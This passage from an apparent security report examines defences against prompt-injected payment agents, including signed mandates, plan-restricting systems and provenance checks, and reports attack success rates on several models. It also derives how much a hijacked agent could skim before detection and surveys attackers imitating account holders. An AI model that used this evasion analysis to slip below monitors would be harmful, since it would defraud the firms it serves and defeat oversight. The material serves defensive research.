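*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA, which restricts the tools, destinations and values that each branch may use. Security-critical values must come from the user or from a source that the plan authorises. If only untrusted material can settle a condition, COBRA asks the user before committing to the plan. The treasurer would therefore have to confirm the change of bank.

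### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate puts the limit in a signed document that the bank or another payment firm can check. The most developed example is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is being standardised by working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2 is designed to limit the harm a compromised agent can do because, according to its *Security and Privacy Considerations*, "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible".

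Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves the final purchase and payment if they are present. If the user will be absent, they sign an "open" mandate beforehand, which sets limits and names the agent's key. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one payment, and ordinary code, not a language model, checks that it complies with the open one.

The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* would suit the invoice agent fairly well:

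| Constraint | What the treasurer might sign each morning |
|---|---|
| Allowed payees | The 40 approved suppliers |
| Amount range | Up to €1,600 per payment |
| Recurrence | On demand, at most 60 payments |
| Budget | €60,000 in total |
| Execution date | Today |

To enforce the budget, the checking firm must keep a running total, since no single payment shows how much the agent has already spent. A mandate can also be limited to one purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that the purchase and payment mandates both contain a hash of the merchant-signed order, so a payment mandate used for a different order fails the check.

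AP2 is designed for shopping and would need one change to handle invoices. It identifies a payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, but not by a bank account number, so the bank would have to link each ID to a verified account. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could name the right supplier but give the wrong account number.

The limits also offer no protection if the mandate omits them. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present includes no constraints, and that the accompanying software reports no violations when the constraint list is empty. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) identifies unenforced payee constraints as a gap in the specification itself.

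Even a correctly signed mandate can record a bad decision. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 doesn't guarantee the trustworthiness of the information behind a mandate. Louck and colleagues tested this with three attacks that used text in product listings, on the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

| What the text made the agent do | Success rate |
|---|---|
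| Fetch another user's payment credentials | 90% |
| Build a cart that differed from what the user was shown | 56% |
| Choose a more expensive product because of a claim about stock or product lineage | 73.3% |

The third attack contains no instruction for a model to refuse, and the cart matches the listing. Louck and colleagues' own defence, A-VIP, blocks the first two attacks without false positives. For the third, it can only prompt the user to confirm spending they hadn't authorised, though a budget stated in advance makes the prompt unnecessary.

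An invoice could contain a similar claim, for instance that the supplier replaced a discontinued part in the order with a more expensive one. A mandate with a €1,600 limit would allow the payment if the total stayed below that, but one tied to the original order and its price would block it.

### Which takeovers each limit covers

The protection also depends on where the check happens. An attacker who controls the machine that enforces a limit can remove it.

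| Limit | Credential theft | Software tampering | Instruction hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, on the firm's machines | Doesn't cover the thief's machine | Applies if the kernel and the monitor are intact | Applies to files, connections and data volumes |
| CaMeL, inside the agent | Doesn't cover the thief's machine | Fails if the attacker alters the interpreter | Applies to the plan, and to values if the firm has set policies |
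| Payment mandate, at the bank | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The mandate is the only one of the three that still limits a thief who has copied the agent's signing key. The thief can pay only the suppliers the mandate lists, within the amounts it sets, until it expires. This assumes the treasurer approves mandates on a system the thief doesn't control.

### Work that is hard to specify

Open-ended tasks are the main difficulty for this position. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details. Other requests name an action but leave the agent to find a detail, such as "pay the bill" in a certain file. The most open requests leave the action itself to a document, such as a to-do list. Eleven of the 16 banking tasks are in the middle group, and so is the invoice agent's work.

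The tasks that are hardest to specify are the most exposed to attack. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, standard attacks succeeded in 43% of cases when the task was fully specified, 64% when a detail was missing and 88% when the action was missing. Limits on the agent kept all three rates low, but some did so by blocking the task as well.

The table compares four defences on GPT-4o-mini, using the rewritten attacks. AgentDojo is the older set of tasks, and AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended. Progent and DRIFT derive the permitted tool calls from the user's request. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace that value to the user.

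| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | – | – |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |

Progent's results show that inferred limits can block legitimate work and still let attacks through. On AgentDyn's everyday-assistant tasks, the agent completed 5% of the legitimate work, and 28.5% of the attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 35% of the same work, and 4% of the attacks succeeded. Restricting where important values may come from seems to work better here than predicting which tools a task will need, at least with this fairly weak model.

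Li's debugging agent is harder to protect. It can't ignore the logs as untrusted, because they contain the evidence it needs to choose its next step. A CaMeL planner would have to write the whole plan without reading them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* acknowledges a similar problem, that a plan written in advance may omit a relevant failure, and combines several sampled plans to reduce it.

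Li is developing a benchmark, TaskBound, to measure this trade-off on computing clusters. Each scenario will pair a task with an explicit policy and an automatic test for violations, including silent changes to scientific parameters. The benchmark should show whether the agent finishes its work, whether planted text redirects it, and whether a defence makes the agent unusable. In a July 2026 paper, Li describes the plan, reports no results, and asks how much the security results will depend on how users specify the task.

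### Asking the user

Several of these designs pass difficult cases to a person. One objection is that people approve prompts by habit. If the treasurer had to confirm all 50 payments a day and one in 1,000 was fraudulent, a fraudulent request would appear about once every 20 working days. The treasurer would probably not still be reading each request carefully.

There seems to be little data on how often people would approve a bad agent payment. AP2 requires a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code, to obtain the user's informed consent, but its specification offers no evidence about how carefully people read such screens. Asking the user can also create a security problem. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sehwag and colleagues in which agents became much more susceptible to planted instructions when they were asking for clarification of an ambiguous request.

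A firm can reduce the number of prompts by asking only about exceptions, such as a new account or a price above the one on the order. A treasurer who sees only a familiar supplier and a normal amount has no reason to refuse, so the prompt would also have to show the old and new account numbers. The treasurer would then have to check the change with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the invoice.

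## How much harm fits inside normal behaviour

People disagree about whether a hijack will show in an agent's behaviour or imitation will hide it, partly because they disagree about how much an attacker can take while the account still looks normal. In simple cases, this amount can be worked out statistically by treating detection as a test between two probability distributions, one for what the detector records when the agent works normally and one for what it records during an attack. This approach measures how far an attack stands out, whereas Wagner and Soto's condition (A ∩ M) determines whether an undetected attack exists.

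### The limit on every detector

Call the normal distribution P₀ and the attacked one P₁. A detector raises an alarm for some set R of possible records, so its false positive rate is P₀(R) and its recall is P₁(R). The total variation distance, as the University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) defines it, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

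TV(P₀, P₁) = max over R of |P₁(R) − P₀(R)| = ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₀(x)|

The maximum covers every possible R, including whichever set the detector uses. It follows that

recall − false positive rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

for any detector, however sophisticated. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes the same limit for software that tries to recognise AI-written essays.

Suppose 20% of a firm's normal payments are small, 60% are medium and 20% are large, and an attack changes these shares to 10%, 60% and 30%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. A detector that flags every large payment has a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, a gap of 10 percentage points. No rule based only on these three size categories can achieve a larger gap on a single payment.

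Total variation is awkward to calculate for a long series of payments, so proofs usually go through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over normal records, of the logarithm of how much more probable each record is under normal work than under attack:

KL(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) × ln(P₀(x) / P₁(x))

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and about 0.058 for the three payment sizes. Its advantage is that it adds up, so n independent payments have n times the divergence of one. Pinsker's inequality then converts it into a limit on the distance:

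TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

For one payment in the example this gives 0.17. The true distance is 0.1, so the inequality is safe but not exact.

### Skimming from 10,000 invoices

Suppose an attacker raises each of n payments by the same amount δ and collects the difference. (The extra money would really go to the suppliers, so the attacker would need their help.) The detector records only amounts, which are independent and follow a bell curve with a known mean of €1,000 and a standard deviation σ of €200. The attack moves the curve by δ without changing its shape. The KL divergence is then δ²/(2σ²) per payment, and Pinsker's inequality gives

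TV ≤ √n × δ / (2σ)

The attacker can keep this below a chosen ε by setting δ = 2σε/√n, which allows a total theft of

n × δ = 2σε√n

With ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the attacker can take 40 cents per payment, or €4,000 in all. The firm pays out about €10 million over the same 200 working days. Even the best possible detector of this theft would have a recall at most 10 percentage points above its false positive rate.

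Larger thefts stand out more. The University of Washington lecture also derives the exact distance between two bell curves, which gives these figures when applied to the average of all 10,000 payments:

| Total stolen | Per payment | Largest gap between recall and false positive rate | Best recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | €0.40 | 8 points | 2% |
| €20,000 | €2 | 38 points | 9% |
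| €40,000 | €4 | 68 points | 37% |
| €80,000 | €8 | 95 points | 95% |

A false positive here means concluding that 200 clean days contained a theft. An ideal detector would probably expose a theft of 0.8% of the firm's spending, but only after most of the money had gone. Some risk of error always remains in this model. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison prove that the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least ½ × e^(−KL), which is above zero whenever the KL divergence is finite.

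The square root appears because legitimate totals also vary. The sum of 10,000 normal payments has a standard deviation of €200 × √10,000 = €20,000, so an extra €4,000 is well within the usual variation. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains the limit on hidden radio signals in the same way. With four times as many payments, the attacker can take twice as much, which is half as large a share of the total.

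A detector loses some of this protection if it discards earlier results. If it tested each period of 20 working days separately, the attacker could take about €1,265 per period without exceeding the same limit in any one test. Over 200 days that comes to roughly €12,600 instead of €4,000.

### Redirecting a single invoice

Redirecting a €1,000 invoice to a new account doesn't change the distribution of amounts, so the total variation distance is zero for a detector that models only amounts. Lowering its threshold from three standard deviations to two would raise both the chance of catching a redirected payment and the false positive rate from 0.27% to 4.6%. The attacker could redirect all 10,000 payments without changing the distribution of amounts.

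The result is very different if the detector also models payees. If the firm legitimately pays a new account in 10 of its 10,000 payments, flagging every new account catches every redirected payment, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The distance for a single payment rises from 0 to at least 0.999. Someone still has to check each flagged payment. A year-end count of 11 new accounts instead of 10 would reveal little, because the count varies by about three from chance alone.

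What a detector records matters more than where its threshold is set. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), which is about detecting AI-written text, argues that moving a threshold only trades false alarms against missed detections, while the overlap between the two classes depends on what the detector observes. Reducing those observations to a cruder score can't increase the separation between the classes and may reduce it. Observing more never makes the best possible detector worse, although a real one may need more training data to benefit.

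Not all additional features help this much. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) considers someone who slips extra jobs into a server's queue while its owner watches either the number of jobs served in each busy period or the period's length. The number of jobs is at least as informative as the length, but the number of extra jobs that can stay hidden grows with √n in both cases. Ramtin, Towsley and colleagues, in *Are Covert DDoS Attacks Facing Multi-Feature Detectors Feasible?*, likewise find that a square-root limit still applies when a detector combines several measures of network traffic, provided the measures jointly follow a bell curve.

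These features are all noisy, and a careful attacker can shift them slightly. The payee is different because a redirected payment goes to an account that almost never appears in normal work. Comparing each payment with its purchase order would similarly help expose skimming. If the two normally match to the cent, a difference of 40 cents stands out on the first invoice.

### The square-root law of covert communication

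The invoice calculation is a close relative of a result by Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. Alice sends a radio message to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to determine whether she is transmitting at all. The theorem assumes that:

- Bob and Willie each receive the signal mixed with random noise, which follows a bell curve and is independent from one moment to the next.
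- Alice and Bob share a secret codebook that Willie doesn't have.
- Alice knows a minimum level for the noise at Willie's receiver.

Alice can then reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n in n transmissions, while the sum of Willie's false alarm and miss probabilities stays above 1 − ε. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n grows, either Willie detects her almost certainly or Bob can't read the message reliably. To detect her, Willie only needs to measure total power.

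Both calculations work because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. Halving the change leaves a quarter of the evidence in each observation, so activity spread thinly over many observations is harder to detect. The difference is that Alice's signal goes up as often as down, so it changes the power of the noise but not its average, whereas a thief has to increase the payments.

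Real invoice amounts rarely follow a bell curve, but the square-root result doesn't require one. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) extends the analysis to noise of almost any shape, as long as it is independent over time. The shape affects the constant that multiplies √n, and the paper derives an upper limit on that constant.

The exponent can fall when the attacker steals in large pieces. *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server* (Jiang, Nain and Towsley, 2020) analyses an intruder who sometimes inserts a job when a server falls idle. With exponentially distributed job lengths, the number of jobs the intruder can hide over n busy periods grows with √n if those jobs average less than twice the length of the owner's. If they average four times the length, it grows with only the fourth root of n. For n = 10,000, that is on the order of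 10 jobs instead of 100. This matters for an agent on a shared computing cluster, which may steal processor time.

### Stealthy attacks on control systems

Control engineers have studied how much damage an attacker can do to a physical process while its measurements still look normal. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) analyses an attacker who replaces the commands sent to the equipment, such as the settings of a pump. The controller predicts each measurement with a Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate a system's state from noisy data, and can apply any test to the results.

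The process must be linear and its behaviour must not change over time. Its noise follows a bell curve and is independent from step to step. The attacker knows the system's parameters and the intended commands, but not the noise. A further condition excludes systems in which some commands leave no trace in the measurements.

Bai and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector with a bounded miss rate can make its false alarm probability shrink faster than e^(−εk) over k steps. This roughly means that each step may add at most ε to the KL divergence. They measure damage by the errors in the controller's predictions. With a single measured output, the attack can multiply the variance of those errors by at most d, where

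d = 1 + 2ε + ln d

For ε = 0.1, d is 1.77, so the variance can rise by 77%. For ε = 0.01, the rise is about 21%. Making the attack ten times stealthier reduces the damage by less than three quarters. If the commands give enough control over the measurements, an attacker can reach the limit by adding random disturbances that make the prediction errors larger without introducing a pattern over time. A pattern would give the detector further evidence.

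At ε = 0, d is 1 and the attacker can't do any damage, provided that damage is measured with the same data the detector examines. Redirecting an invoice leaves the amounts unchanged but still costs the invoice firm €1,000.

A fixed allowance at every step also lets evidence accumulate. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) argues that a detector will eventually discover such an attack, so it uses a stricter definition that limits the gap between the detection and false alarm rates at all times. The looser definition may still suit an attacker who can finish quickly. An attacker who skims €20 from every invoice would have €32,000 by the time an ideal detector with a 1% false positive rate reached 95% recall, after 32 working days.

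The divergence is also only a substitute for the error rates, which are often too hard to calculate. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses it for this reason but cautions that it may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods.

### When the limit doesn't protect the firm

The limits restrict an attacker who needs many small, measurable changes, but a single action can be catastrophic. Total variation depends on how often two records differ, regardless of the harm. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that if two systems behave differently on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the total variation distance between their outputs on a randomly chosen input is at most ε. If a hijacked agent does 9,999 jobs properly and leaks the payroll on one, the distance for a random job is at most 0.0001. A detector that checks every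 action might flag the leak, but perhaps only after the data has left.

An attacker may also hijack many agents at once. If 1,000 firms like this one each run their own detector, the attacker can skim €4,000 from each, for a total of €4 million. A bank that pooled all their payments in one test would reduce the total to 2σε√(10,000,000), or about €126,000, if the attacker skims equally from every firm. *Fundamental Scaling Laws of Covert DDoS Attacks* (Ramtin, Nain and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar result for attacks that flood a target with traffic from hijacked home devices. It shows that the traffic that can escape detection grows with the square root of the number of compromised homes, and evaluates this on data from thousands of home routers.

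Protection weakens further when the baseline is wide or badly estimated. Tripling the standard deviation to €600 triples the theft to €12,000. The calculation also assumed that the detector has the true mean. If it instead estimated the mean from 1,000 clean payments, with the original standard deviation of €200, it would typically be off by about €6. The attacker could then take about €13,300 over 10,000 payments under the same 10-point limit. Over longer periods, the amount the attacker could take within that limit would level off at about €1.26 per payment, so the total would grow with n instead of √n.

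Research on covert communication reaches a similar conclusion. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) explains that a detector can normally learn the noise level from quiet periods, which restores the square-root law. The sender can then hide only on the order of √n bits in n channel uses. If a jammer keeps changing the noise, earlier measurements don't reveal its current level, and the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to n, even from an optimal detector. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) adds that the hidden rate still falls towards zero as the sender tolerates less and less risk of detection.

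A firm's spending can change in the same way without anyone interfering. A 1% rise in suppliers' prices adds €10 to the average payment, 25 times as much as the skimmed 40 cents. A detector that allowed for ordinary inflation would have to tolerate a shift worth €100,000 over 10,000 payments.

When the harm is disclosure, the amount of data taken may be a poor measure of the damage, because one stolen encryption key could expose everything it protects. With ε = 0.1 and equal noise at both receivers, the method that Bash and colleagues describe carries only about 10 bits in 10,000 transmissions. Sending a 128-bit key would take about 1.6 million transmissions, which is a lot for invoices but perhaps not for network traffic.

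A hijacked agent may not need a hidden channel if its ordinary requests reveal enough. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) examines groups of agents that explore a service together, dividing the work so that each one looks harmless. If their combined requests have exactly the same distribution as legitimate ones, no detector that observes only those requests can do better than chance. The defender must then get more context (for example, through stronger authorisation), disclose less to everyone, or accept some leakage.

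### When the attacker misjudges the limit

In all these calculations, the attacker knows a great deal. To choose 40 cents, the invoice thief needs to know the standard deviation, how many payments the detector will examine and that it records only amounts. A thief who thought the standard deviation was €600 when it was really €200 would take €12,000, which would raise the largest gap between the detector's recall and false positive rate from 8 percentage points to 24.

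If Alice doesn't know the minimum level of Willie's noise, Bash and colleagues guarantee only that she can send a number of bits that grows more slowly than √n, because she has to keep reducing her power to avoid detection. Bai and colleagues' attacker has to know the intended commands and the system's parameters, but doesn't need to observe the state of the process.

An attacker who can alter only some of the payments can also do less harm within normal behaviour. A dishonest supplier that sends one invoice a day could inflate its 200 invoices by a total of about €566, if the detector keeps a separate, accurate profile for each supplier and that supplier's amounts also vary by €200.

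The attacker's worst mistake would be to misjudge which features the detector uses. A skimming scheme that perfectly matches the usual distribution of payment amounts fails on its first payment if the bank can also check payments against the purchase orders.

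## Whether attackers imitate account holders in practice

The attacker in those calculations studies the baseline and stays just inside it. Real attackers may not bother, since many want easy access to a large number of accounts and can move on when one attempt fails. Much of the evidence comes from research comparing thieves' logins to online services with those of the accounts' owners. It mostly concerns people with stolen passwords, not hijacked agents, but it shows how much attackers copy owners' behaviour and how much copying helps them.

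### How a service scores a login

Many services check more than the password. In risk-based authentication, the service compares the circumstances of a login with the user's earlier logins and lets the user in if they match. Otherwise, it asks for further proof, such as a code sent by text message, or refuses the login.

Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published the first public evaluation of such a system, using data from the professional network LinkedIn. Their prototype examines two features. One is the internet address, and the other is the user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser and operating system. The basic score is

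score = Π [ p(attack | x_k) × p(x_k) / p(x_k | user) ] × p(user | attack) / p(user | legitimate)

where x_k is the value of feature k and Π means that the terms for all the features are multiplied together. The share of all the site's logins with that value is p(x_k), and p(x_k | user) is the share of this user's own logins. The term p(attack | x_k) is the value's reputation, for example whether an address belongs to a network of infected computers. The final fraction compares how often attackers target this user with how often the user logs in.

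Suppose the treasurer's usual internet provider accounts for 2% of a site's logins and 80% of the treasurer's, and the treasurer's usual browser accounts for 30% of the site's logins and 90% of the treasurer's. Leaving out reputation and the final fraction, a login with that provider and browser scores (0.02 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.9), or about 0.008. A thief uses a provider that accounts for 1% of the site's logins and 0.5% of the treasurer's, and a browser that accounts for 10% of the site's logins and 2% of the treasurer's. The thief's login scores (0.01 / 0.005) × (0.1 / 0.02), or 10.

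| What the thief copies | Score | Compared with the treasurer's own login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1,200 times as high |
| The browser | 0.67 | 80 times as high |
| The browser and the provider | 0.008 | The same |

After the thief has copied both, only the reputation of the address can distinguish the two logins. If the site's records indicate that the thief's address is 20 times as likely to be abusive as the treasurer's, the thief's score is 20 times as high.

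An address the user has never used would make p(x_k | user) zero and the score impossible to calculate. Freeman and colleagues therefore set aside some probability for new values, with more for new addresses from a provider or country the user has used before. A login from a hotel in the treasurer's own country then looks less suspicious than one from a new country.

### How well the scores catch imitators

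Freeman and colleagues built their profiles from six months of logins and tested them on the next six months. The test data included about 300,000 legitimate logins, one real attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. The researchers also simulated four attackers who had the right passwords. The table shows how many attacks their best model caught when it challenged 10% of legitimate logins.

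| Attacker | What the attacker copies | Caught | Caught without reputation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, password only | Nothing | 100% | 99% |
| Simulated botnet | Nothing, but varies addresses and browsers | 99% | 97% |
| Simulated, some research | The victim's country | 99% | 80% |
| Simulated, after phishing the victim | The victim's country and exact user agent | 74% | 19% |
| Real botnet | Unknown | 95% | 99% |
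| Real compromised accounts | Unknown | 77% | 60% |

Imitation clearly works when the service can check only the user's history. Challenging logins at random would catch 10% of the attackers, so catching 19% is a poor result. Reputation scores restored most of the protection because the simulated thief had to connect from addresses available to thieves, which often had a record of abuse. A hijacked invoice agent, however, connects from a server that presumably has a clean record.

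The real thieves were about as hard to catch as the simulated phishers. In 93.3% of the compromised cases, the login came from a country in the owner's history, compared with 96.3% of legitimate logins. The share of all thieves who copy their victims' location may be lower, because LinkedIn's existing defences took the country into account, so the thieves who got in were disproportionately the ones with a plausible location. In the botnet attack, which those defences mostly blocked, only 1% of the logins came from a familiar country.

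Records of attempted attacks give a better idea of how common imitation is. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) analysed 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users of a Norwegian telecommunications company over about a year. About 97% of the attacks identified, or 2.2 million, came from a different country than the victim's, so the attackers had usually not taken even the simple step of using a local address. However, the researchers identified attacks partly from a list of known attack addresses, so they could easily have missed attackers using local addresses that were not on the list.

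The company's security team had also confirmed 87 successful takeovers. Wiefling and colleagues replayed these takeovers against a version of Freeman's formula that used no reputation scores or other attack data, and measured how often it would have interrupted a typical legitimate user with 12 earlier logins.

| Takeovers caught | How often the legitimate user must give extra proof |
|---|---|
| 68 of 87 (78%) | Every sixth login |
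| 72 of 87 (83%) | More than every second login |
| 78 of 87 (90%) | Every login |

By comparison, the model caught 99% of simulated attackers who copied their victims' country and likely browsers, while interrupting the user at every fourth login. Some of the real attackers evidently resembled their victims more closely than the simulated ones. The figures for real attacks may still overstate the detector's performance, because the sample contains only takeovers that somebody noticed.

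At a setting that caught 99% of the simulated targeted attackers, people who logged in daily had to give extra proof of identity about every fourth time, while people who logged in weekly or less often had to do so almost every time. A person can usually type in a code within a minute, but an agent working unattended would have to wait for the treasurer. If the agent could read the code itself, whoever controls the agent could read it too.

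*Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) suggests limiting what a session may do based on the risk that remains after login scoring, weighed against the importance of each operation and the functionality the user would lose. This response doesn't depend on a second login check. For instance, a bank might let a slightly unusual session view invoices but not change a supplier's account number.

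### What attackers choose to copy

To imitate an account holder, attackers have to know which features a service checks, and services rarely publish this. In *Is This Really You?*, Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020) had to work out from the outside which features eight popular services used. Makowski and Pöhn (2023) retested Google, Amazon and Facebook in the same way in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, and several of their test cases rarely triggered an extra check. An attacker may therefore get into an account at some services without much imitation.

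Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, followed 780 users for 1.8 years and found that small adjustments to the settings could greatly change both security and convenience. In the Norwegian data, a simpler model looked only for exact matches with the user's history. A tiny change in its threshold cut its protection against attackers who routed their traffic through the victim's country from 96% to 53%.

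Freeman and colleagues classify features partly by whether a thief can learn them from one intercepted login and how hard they are to fake. The user agent is easy to learn and takes almost no effort to fake. An IP address is also easy to learn, but connecting from the same provider takes some effort. A thief can't learn the usual time between logins from one login, but this feature barely separated thieves from owners in the LinkedIn data.

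Makers of password-stealing tools appear to have concentrated on the feature that login checks were known to use, the victim's internet address. Google (2017) and the University of California, Berkeley, studied black markets for stolen passwords from March 2016 to March 2017. According to Security Magazine, 82% of the phishing tools and 74% of the keyloggers (programs that record typing) tried to collect this address, while only 18% tried to collect phone numbers and the make and model of the device.

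A service can make location harder to fake by measuring how long a message takes to travel to the user's device and back. Wiefling and colleagues (2022) found this a promising replacement for the IP address, because an attacker would need a device in the right area. It would not help against a hijacked agent, because the agent's server is already in the right area.

### What hijackers do once they are inside

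Login checks seem to have deterred a lot of crude hijacking in the early 2010s. iTnews' *Google kills account hijacks with statistics* reports that, according to Google, hijackings had fallen by 99.7% from their 2011 peak, although Google did not disclose the number of attempts. Some of the remaining hijackers worked by hand.

Google researchers studied manual account hijackers between 2011 and 2014. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) reports about nine manual hijackings a day per million active users. The researchers planted 200 fake logins on phishing pages, and criminals tried 20% of them within half an hour. Once inside a real account, a hijacker spent an average of three minutes deciding whether it was worth exploiting, mostly by searching the email for bank details and looking through the contacts.

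This kind of searching gave away the thieves in Ben Salem and Stolfo's experiment. The hijackers do not seem to have tried to use the account as its owner would. They put their effort into deceiving the owner's contacts by imitating the owner in messages, often asking for money in a partly personalised scam. Those contacts were then 36 times as likely to have their own accounts hijacked as randomly chosen users were.

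In a more recent study of business accounts, *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts*, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2020) started with 989 hijacked Microsoft Office 365 accounts from August 2019 to January 2020. They used a month of earlier logins to build a profile of each user's countries, states or provinces, and devices. They attributed a login to the attacker if it came from a new country, or if both the state or province and the device were new.

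Of the 713 accounts with enough history, 653 (92%) had at least one login that broke these rules. Shah and colleagues examined 10 of the other 60. In six, the attacker had logged in only from states the owner normally used, which the researchers regard as likely evasion. The other four were ambiguous.

A minority of attackers blended in well enough to pass two simple rules. But the sample contained only accounts where a commercial detector from Barracuda Networks had flagged something and the victim's staff had confirmed a hijacking, so it excluded any attacker who fooled the detector completely. Some attackers may also have matched the account holder's location by luck.

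Shah and colleagues limited the rest of their analysis to 159 accounts so that a few heavily attacked organisations wouldn't dominate it. The attackers were active over more than one day in 51% of these accounts, and for a week or longer in over a third. In 78%, they opened only email. A detector that looks for unfamiliar applications would have missed most of these attackers, but one that reviewed a week of activity at a time could still have limited the damage.

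Jadhav (2026) reports in *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* that attackers now use agents to steal logins. Automation could also make it easier to imitate account holders, because a program can look up each victim's usual country and browser without the manual work that once limited hijackers to a few accounts.

### Buying a victim's profile

Some criminals sell data for imitating account holders. Campobasso and Allodi (2020), in *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, investigated an invitation-only Russian market that offered profiles of more than 260,000 internet users. A profile contained the victim's passwords, cookies (small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser) and technical details that distinguish the victim's browser from others. The seller collected this data with malware on the victim's computer.

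A buyer could load the profile into a browser and appear to a website as the victim's machine. Most features in Freeman's formula then have the owner's usual values. If the cookie belongs to a session still open, the website may not ask for a password or a code. The malware could keep running on the victim's computer, so the seller could update the profile when the victim changed a password.

The market shows that login scoring had become enough of an obstacle that criminals paid to get around it. It is weaker evidence of how often the profiles worked, although buyers would presumably have stopped paying if websites kept refusing logins that used them.

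Police from 17 countries took down the best-known market of this type, Genesis Market, in April 2023. The US Department of Justice said Genesis had offered data from more than 1.5 million infected computers, including over 80 million sets of account credentials. The malware that collects such data is still in use.

An attacker can use a purchased profile to imitate the owner's machine, but the profile doesn't come with the ongoing real work that hides a hijacked agent's malicious actions.

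### Forging the way someone types or touches a screen

Behavioural biometrics are meant to recognise a person from how they use a device. For typing, the software records how long the user holds each key and the time between keys. For a mouse, it records the speed, curvature and pauses of each movement, and for a touchscreen, it also records the position, length and pressure of each stroke. The software can keep measuring throughout a session, so an attacker needs more than a stolen cookie to pass as the user.

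One simple typing score is the average distance from the owner's usual timings, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the owner's timings for three intervals average 110, 140 and 95 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 10. A thief who takes 150, 200 and 125 milliseconds is off by 4, 3 and 3 standard deviations, for a score of 3.3. If the owner's timings follow bell curves, the owner's own score averages about 0.8.

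A program given those averages and standard deviations can generate random timings from the same curves, and its score will also average 0.8. A better detector would measure relationships between successive intervals, which the program would then also have to copy. How well an attacker can imitate the owner therefore depends mainly on how much of the owner's behaviour the attacker has recorded.

People can learn to imitate how someone else uses a touchscreen. In *Targeted Mimicry Attacks on Touch Input Based Implicit Authentication Schemes*, Khan, Hengartner and Vogel (2016) tested three systems that recognise smartphone users by touch, with 256 pairs of attackers and victims. Attackers who had watched the victim use the phone got past the systems 84% of the time, and most of the successful ones had watched for less than two minutes. Attackers who practised with the victim's recorded touch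 data succeeded 86% of the time.

Earlier tests missed the problem because their attackers weren't trying to imitate anyone, which was also a weakness of Schonlau's experiment with UNIX commands. These results concern people who had a specific victim to study, and they don't show that criminals routinely imitate their victims. An attacker with malware on the victim's device has less need to, since the victim can do the typing before the malware changes the payment.

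### When the real customer makes the payment

The closest human parallel to an instruction hijack is an authorised payment scam, in which the criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. The account holder logs in as usual on their own device, and so passes every check on typing or location.

The version that targets businesses is almost the same as the attack on the invoice agent. A criminal poses as a supplier or a manager, says the bank details have changed, and waits for an employee to pay. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024* records 21,442 complaints of this and similar email fraud against businesses, with losses of about $2.8 billion.

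Customers in Britain lost £450.7 million to authorised payment scams in 2024, according to the *Annual Fraud Report* (2025) of UK Finance, the banking trade body. They lost £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, up 12% on a year earlier, according to UK Finance's half-year figures. Banks are much better at stopping unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the customer tries to take the money, for example with a stolen card or a hijacked account. In 2024 they stopped 67p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal this way.

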